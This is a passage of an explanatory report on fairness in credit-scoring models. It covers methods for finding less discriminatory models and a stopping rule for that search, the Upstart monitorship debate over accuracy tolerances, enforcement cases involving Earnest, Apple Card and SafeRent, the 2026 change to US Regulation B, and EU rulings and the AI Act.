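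Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. However, a lender with full information about its applicants could quickly get as close to the best answer as it liked. Computational difficulty is therefore a poor excuse for missing a large improvement, though it is a reasonable excuse for missing a tiny one.

Real lenders have only samples, so the researchers tried a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained a model 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of people, and tested it on another. In data on who earned over $50,000, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for a random forest. The random forest also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less useful. In a much smaller German credit dataset,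 where the gap was already tiny, the search made no reliable difference. The chosen model had the smallest gap among new people only about 1 per cent of the time, no better than picking one of the 100 at random.

This is also a problem for anyone who judges a lender's search afterwards. A lender acting in good faith may reject a model that later turns out to be the fairest. A critic who already has the data can always construct a rule that looks perfect, such as one that approves only those in the lender's old records who repaid, and every applicant since. That rule would have perfect accuracy in the old data and no gap in the new, but it would bankrupt the lender. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on new people. They require it to be at least as accurate as the original, which is stricter than the 1 to 2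 per cent tolerance some lenders allow.

### When to stop searching

Sceptics worry that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues proposed a stopping rule, first published in December 2025, that limits how much a lender can expect to gain by continuing. After training t models, the lender may stop when

g × p < c / b, with p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

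Here g is the smallest gap so far, p is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, for example 5 per cent. c is the cost of training another model, and b is the value of reducing the gap by 100 percentage points.

Suppose the smallest gap is 10 points, and the lender thinks another model is worth training only if that model can be expected to narrow the gap by at least 0.1 points. After 100 models, p is 7.4 per cent, so the expected gain could be as much as 0.74 points, and the lender should continue. If it finds nothing better, it can stop after 985 models.

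The rule is deliberately cautious. The chance that the 101st model beats the first 100 is only about 1 per cent on average, but the rule must also hold after an unlucky start and when a lender decides during training when to stop. It also allows for the possibility that any better model might eliminate the gap. In the researchers' tests, after about 60 models, another model was expected to bring an improvement of only hundredths of a per cent. Following the rule typically meant training tens of models too many, and more still with logistic regression and mortgage data. That hardly matters when a model costs $0.00004 to train, as theirs did, but a large lender's models would cost more.

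The guarantee covers only repeated, independent runs of one training procedure. A lender could retrain the same logistic regression 1,000 times and correctly certify that more retraining wasn't worthwhile, even if removing a variable would have halved the gap. Hays and colleagues see the rule as one part of a wider search. The lender also chooses how much a smaller gap is worth, though an outsider can estimate that value from the lender's decision to stop.

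### Examiners and executives

US financial regulators can examine a lender without a complaint, whereas employment regulators mostly wait for one. Participants said these examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer's team searched for fairer models mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". A vendor who had worked with insurers saw no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would do it only if required. This comparison only suggests that examinations lead to more testing, because insurers differ from banks in other ways too.

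Fear of examiners can also lead lenders to do work mainly for show. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search for a fairer model. Lenders often prepare a memo for regulators that describes the model, its test results and the business reasons for any remaining gap.

If lenders do this work mainly because of examinations, it depends on what examiners look for. Before the 2026 change to Regulation B, the CFPB had already said in a memo that it would not bring bias cases based solely on statistics. The interviews took place before the regulation changed, so lenders may now do less than the participants described.

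Even when a team finds a fairer model, executives can decline it and accept the legal risk. They usually also make the final decision on how much accuracy the lender may give up, and some lenders allow no loss. One vendor described model builders who would reject a KS of 0.49 because the current model had 0.50, and another had heard builders argue that a change of one millionth in AUC was meaningful. Yet lenders may let the performance of a model in use fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent before they rebuild it, and the first vendor asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a gap between groups. A bank lawyer, however, didn't think lenders had to make "unprofitable decisions".

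### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart and its monitors argued about this for years without reaching agreement. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned that Upstart's use of education data might harm minority borrowers. They and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax to test the model. The firm found no evidence that individual variables acted as proxies for race, but it found an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for black applicants. It also identified an alternative model that would probably have been good enough and would have narrowed the gap. Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the two sides turned to arguing about what rule Upstart should follow in future.

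The monitors and Upstart both used an error score on which lower is better. The monitors averaged the current model's error over five slices of data, and this average had a standard error of 10 points. They would accept any fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the current model's. Upstart instead compared the current model with the fairer one on each slice, to see whether one was reliably worse.

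These methods can give different results. Suppose the current model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on the five slices, and the alternative is 5 points worse on each. The standard error of the current model's average is about 7 points, so the monitors would accept the alternative, while Upstart would see that it was worse on every slice. Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether the alternative is less accurate, but the monitors were asking whether so small a difference matters in practice.

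The monitors argued that lenders already accept some uncertainty about how a model will perform when they adopt it. They also relied on the official commentary on Regulation B, under which a lender could be at fault if less harmful means could "reasonably" serve its needs equally well. They then tested a fairer model on later loans. Its error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on loans from the original period, but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. The later result is weaker evidence than it looks because the monitors had used some of the later data to decide which variables to remove.

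Upstart replied that the monitors' method was statistically unsound and would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy, in the words of Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. Upstart depends on banks and investors to fund loans, and they care a great deal about accurate predictions. The monitors' own estimates gave some support to Upstart's concern. They expected a fairer model to benefit Upstart directly, but thought its effects on lenders and investors might hurt the company indirectly.

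Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warns that a lender will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model if it insists that the model be as accurate as its current one, and that testing could then become "window-dressing". Alternatives usually do slightly worse because the builders have tuned the current model to do well on the chosen measure.

The monitors were right that a tolerance of zero would defeat the purpose of most searches, but their own rule has the flaw that the permitted loss depends on the number of slices used. By their calculation, using 15 slices instead of five would cut it from about 10 points to 5, although a given loss of accuracy would cost the business just as much. A lender with less data could also have to accept a larger loss. A better starting point, which some lenders use, would be how much they already let a model deteriorate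 before rebuilding it. A model that starts out less accurate may need rebuilding sooner, but a lender could estimate that cost and include it in the decision.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitors' other recommendations, including one to search for a fairer model whenever the adverse impact ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a new search method using adversarial training but, citing the cost, generally planned to use it only when the ratio falls below 0.80. Upstart says its approach can reduce gaps substantially, but the monitors did not verify this. Upstart and the monitors both asked regulators to explain when a lender should adopt a fairer model.

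## Court cases and enforcement: what came to light and under which law

Court cases about scores have exposed internal records that researchers would not otherwise have seen, but the two sides usually settle before a court decides whether anyone broke the law. In the US, the usual way to challenge a score that unintentionally harms one group is a disparate impact claim. At the last step of such a claim, the question is how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow a gap between groups. Upstart and its monitors never agreed on the answer. Since July 2026, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination has rejected disparate impact claims.

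### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case, the Supreme Court established that job requirements can be illegally discriminatory even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and the Court ruled against the company because it could not show that they had anything to do with doing the work well.

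Such a claim now usually has three steps. The claimant must first identify a practice and show that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a gap in results is not enough unless the claimant can point to a policy that causes it. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would also meet that need.

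Suppose an applicant challenges the most accurate of the four models that Dana's lender considered, because its adverse impact ratio is only 0.76. The lender replies that the model predicts default well, with an AUC of 0.800. The applicant points to the alternative with a ratio of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.788. The outcome depends on whether the alternative serves the lender's needs well enough, and reasonable people can disagree about whether it does, given that its AUC is 0.012 lower.

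An applicant could hardly get that far alone, because she doesn't know who else was refused and can't build an alternative model without the lender's data. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, and state attorneys general can demand them before they sue.

### Earnest: other people's defaults

Massachusetts used such powers to investigate Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, and the two sides reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025. The Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presented it as a case about artificial intelligence. But the settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the original refinancing model as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen because they expected them to predict default. That model had a weaker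 statistical basis than even Fair Isaac's early printed scorecards.

One variable was the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit file could get different scores because of how other students from their colleges had repaid their loans. The office alleged that the variable penalised black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest had stopped using it in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

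The office gave no figure for the gap and did not explain how it had determined applicants' race. It also did not report whether a college's default rate still predicted default among applicants with similar finances, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate had predictive value of its own or only stood in for something else, as district did for income in the earlier example.

Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither US citizenship nor a green card, without considering whether they could repay. The office alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

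Some of the most revealing allegations concern Earnest's staff. Company policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations. The office alleged that, in practice, underwriters could override the model on both approvals and prices until 2018, with no written rules for overrides and no settled way to record them. For example, they could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Internal messages mentioned concerns that staff were misapplying adjustments, as well as individual underwriters' biases.

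Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the new model was built partly to predict the company's decisions instead of repayment, so it could have inherited any bias in those decisions.

Staff who refused an application had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the education variables that the models used. If the right reason was missing, staff picked another, so an applicant whose college had lowered her score might have tried to fix the wrong problem. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its compliance officer never received any of the written certifications that company policy required for new lending criteria.

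Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, and no court ruled on the evidence. The claims about menus, policies and dates are fairly easy to check against company records. The claim of disparate impact is harder to assess because the office did not publish the analysis behind it.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year, keep detailed records of them and give accurate reasons for refusals. It also bars the company from using a college's default rate or rank. The $2.5 million goes to the state, and the attorney general decides whether any of it reaches borrowers.

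### Apple Card: an accusation the data did not support

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. New York's Department of Financial Services then investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

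The department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and published its report in March 2021. It found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. In the complaints it reviewed, the bank's decisions had lawful explanations, such as differences in income, debt or missed payments. Some couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person separately. Someone who had mainly been an authorised user on a spouse's card could have a weaker credit record than the spouse. The department found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

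A regulator based this finding on far more evidence than the public complaints offered. But comparing people with similar credit records cannot show whether the records themselves put women at a disadvantage. Any effect on average scores is probably small, since Bakker and colleagues found them nearly identical for men and women.

### SafeRent: a score that ignored the voucher

SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict how reliable an applicant will be as a tenant. Mary Louis, a black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, under which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. The management company refused her because of her score. She offered references showing she had paid her rent on time for years, but the company told her it did not accept appeals.

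Louis and another renter sued in 2022. They alleged that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for the voucher. The plaintiffs argued that the score disproportionately harmed black and Hispanic renters because these renters have lower credit scores on average and more often use vouchers.

In July 2023 a federal judge allowed housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed, although the company argued that landlords made the decisions. The ruling meant that the Fair Housing Act could apply to a company that only supplies scores. It did not establish that SafeRent's score was discriminatory, because a judge assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true.

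SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million in a settlement that the court approved in November 2024. It did not admit wrongdoing and maintained that its scores complied with the law. It also agreed that for five years it would not show a score for voucher holders unless independent experts had validated the score. At a trial, the plaintiffs could have proposed a score that took the voucher into account as the less harmful alternative, but no court decided whether that would have worked.

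### How cases come to light

Internal messages and missing certifications can show how a score came to disadvantage a group, which an analysis of loan outcomes rarely can. But court and enforcement cases are a small and unusual sample. The Apple Card inquiry began because married couples could compare their credit limits and one of the husbands had a large online following. Most refused applicants can't compare their result with a similar applicant's, and a lender whose score disadvantages thousands of people may never face a complaint.

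Settlements are also poor evidence of guilt. A company may pay to avoid legal costs and bad publicity even if it expects to win, and a regulator may accept less than it could get at trial because its staff have other cases. The three cases can show which practices investigators and plaintiffs thought worth challenging and what companies agreed to change, but not how common discrimination is.

### The federal rule of April 2026

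Massachusetts based its case against Earnest partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. At the time, the CFPB's interpretation in Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims under the Act. The CFPB reversed that interpretation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. According to the new official commentary, as reproduced by NCLC, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies that someone "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group.

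Under this interpretation, the lender in the district example would be liable only if it had chosen district because of the groups living there. Massachusetts did not allege that Earnest had any such motive for using colleges' default rates.

The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks language that covers the effects of an action as well as the reasons for it. The Supreme Court has looked for such language when allowing disparate impact claims under other laws.

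| Law | Key wording | Disparate impact claims allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, employment | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (1971) |
| Age discrimination law, one provision | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (2005) |
| Age discrimination law, another provision | "otherwise discriminate" because of age | No (2005) |
| Fair Housing Act, sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes (2015) |
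| Fair Housing Act, property lending | "discriminate" because of race | Yes (2015) |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "discriminate" on the basis of race | Supreme Court has not decided |

The fifth row is a problem for this argument, because the housing law's lending provision also lacks language about effects. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit law, by contrast, permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a sound scoring system. But the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after passing the original provision.

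The CFPB also objects that regulators had based the effects test solely on congressional reports and had not examined the Act's text. It worries that the test leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies and discourages them from trying new methods. Lenders do consider race when they search for a less discriminatory algorithm, because they compare models by the size of their racial gaps. Whether this is a reason to drop the test depends on whether choosing a model that way is a kind of discrimination.

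### The critics' reply

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Association of Consumer Advocates argued in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the phrase "on the basis of" allows disparate impact claims. Critics point out that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the credit law. The CFPB replies that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice of phrase is weak evidence.

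Critics have better evidence in the Act's history. A Senate report from 1976 says that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and names *Griggs* as a guide. The report concerns the text now in force because Congress re-enacted the whole Act that year, though supporters of the new rule object that Congress had written the ban on discrimination two years earlier. According to one commenter, a witness at a hearing before the original Act warned that defining discrimination as an "invidious distinction" might imply a need to prove intent. The subcommittee then dropped the definition.

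Critics also argue that courts setting punitive damages under the Act must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that the provision may only distinguish between degrees of intent, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. This is possible, but the critics' reading is more natural.

The CFPB's argument about the Act's wording is reasonable, but its critics have the stronger case about what Congress wanted, and courts will have to decide which matters more. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act allows disparate impact claims, with little discussion of its text, and two others have assumed so without deciding. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts, not agencies, have the final say on what a law means. The CFPB relies on that decision to justify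 correcting the old regulation, but the decision also leaves judges free to reject the new one.

Critics also worry about cases in which nobody can prove a motive. NCRC's *CFPB Final Rule Dismantles Disparate Impact Under ECOA* gives the example of a lender whose minimum loan size shuts out people who want small mortgages. But the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, so a minimum on car or business loans would illustrate the change better.

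### Two lawsuits and the laws that remain

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB's acting director lacked the authority to issue it. It also says the CFPB allowed too little time for comments, answered them inadequately and carried out a flawed cost-benefit analysis. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

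The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC helps represent them, so its account is not neutral. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new case as widening an ongoing legal battle.

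Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The Act would not help Dana, who wanted to buy a car, or someone applying for a credit card or an ordinary student loan. They would have to rely on state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have particularly strong ones. Massachusetts had also accused Earnest of unfair practices under state consumer law, so it may still be able to bring similar cases.

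The housing rules may change too. In 2023 a federal court upheld the latest disparate impact rule from the housing department (HUD), and opponents appealed. HUD told the appeals court in December 2025 that it intended to reconsider the rule, and the next month it proposed to rescind its disparate impact regulations (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule*, 2026). Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that rescinding them would remove the official three-step test and leave courts to work out the standard. People could still bring claims, because HUD cannot repeal the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, but the outcomes would be harder to predict.

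Federal supervision has also weakened. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders could test less as a result, since their staff described examinations as a main reason for testing. But one commenter on the CFPB's proposal expected banks to keep their programmes because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Some lenders that supported the rule asked for confirmation that they could continue to estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. NFHA (2026) reported that in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields.

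### Europe: explanations and duties to test

European law has a version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, but its best-known rulings on credit scores concern data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In many of these cases the person can ask for human review and contest the result.

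SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued that these limits did not apply to it because it only supplied scores, much as SafeRent had argued about landlords. The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a gap in the law could leave people unable to get an explanation, because the agency could refuse on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

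The ruling does not cover every credit score. A score may not be decisive enough to be covered if a bank's staff seriously consider other evidence and often depart from the score. National courts have to examine how each lender uses the score.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. For Dana, such an explanation could be that paying $200 off her card would have raised her score from 640 to 675. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give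 the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

An explanation of this kind can help someone correct an error or improve their score, but it can't show whether the score disadvantages a group, because that requires other people's results. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of these high-risk systems must examine the training data for possible bias, document how the system works, and allow for human oversight. Many lenders must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

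The Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Such data, if someone has collected it, could give auditors better information than guesses based on names and addresses. It is less clear whether a traditional scorecard like Dana's counts as an AI system.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the requirements for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.
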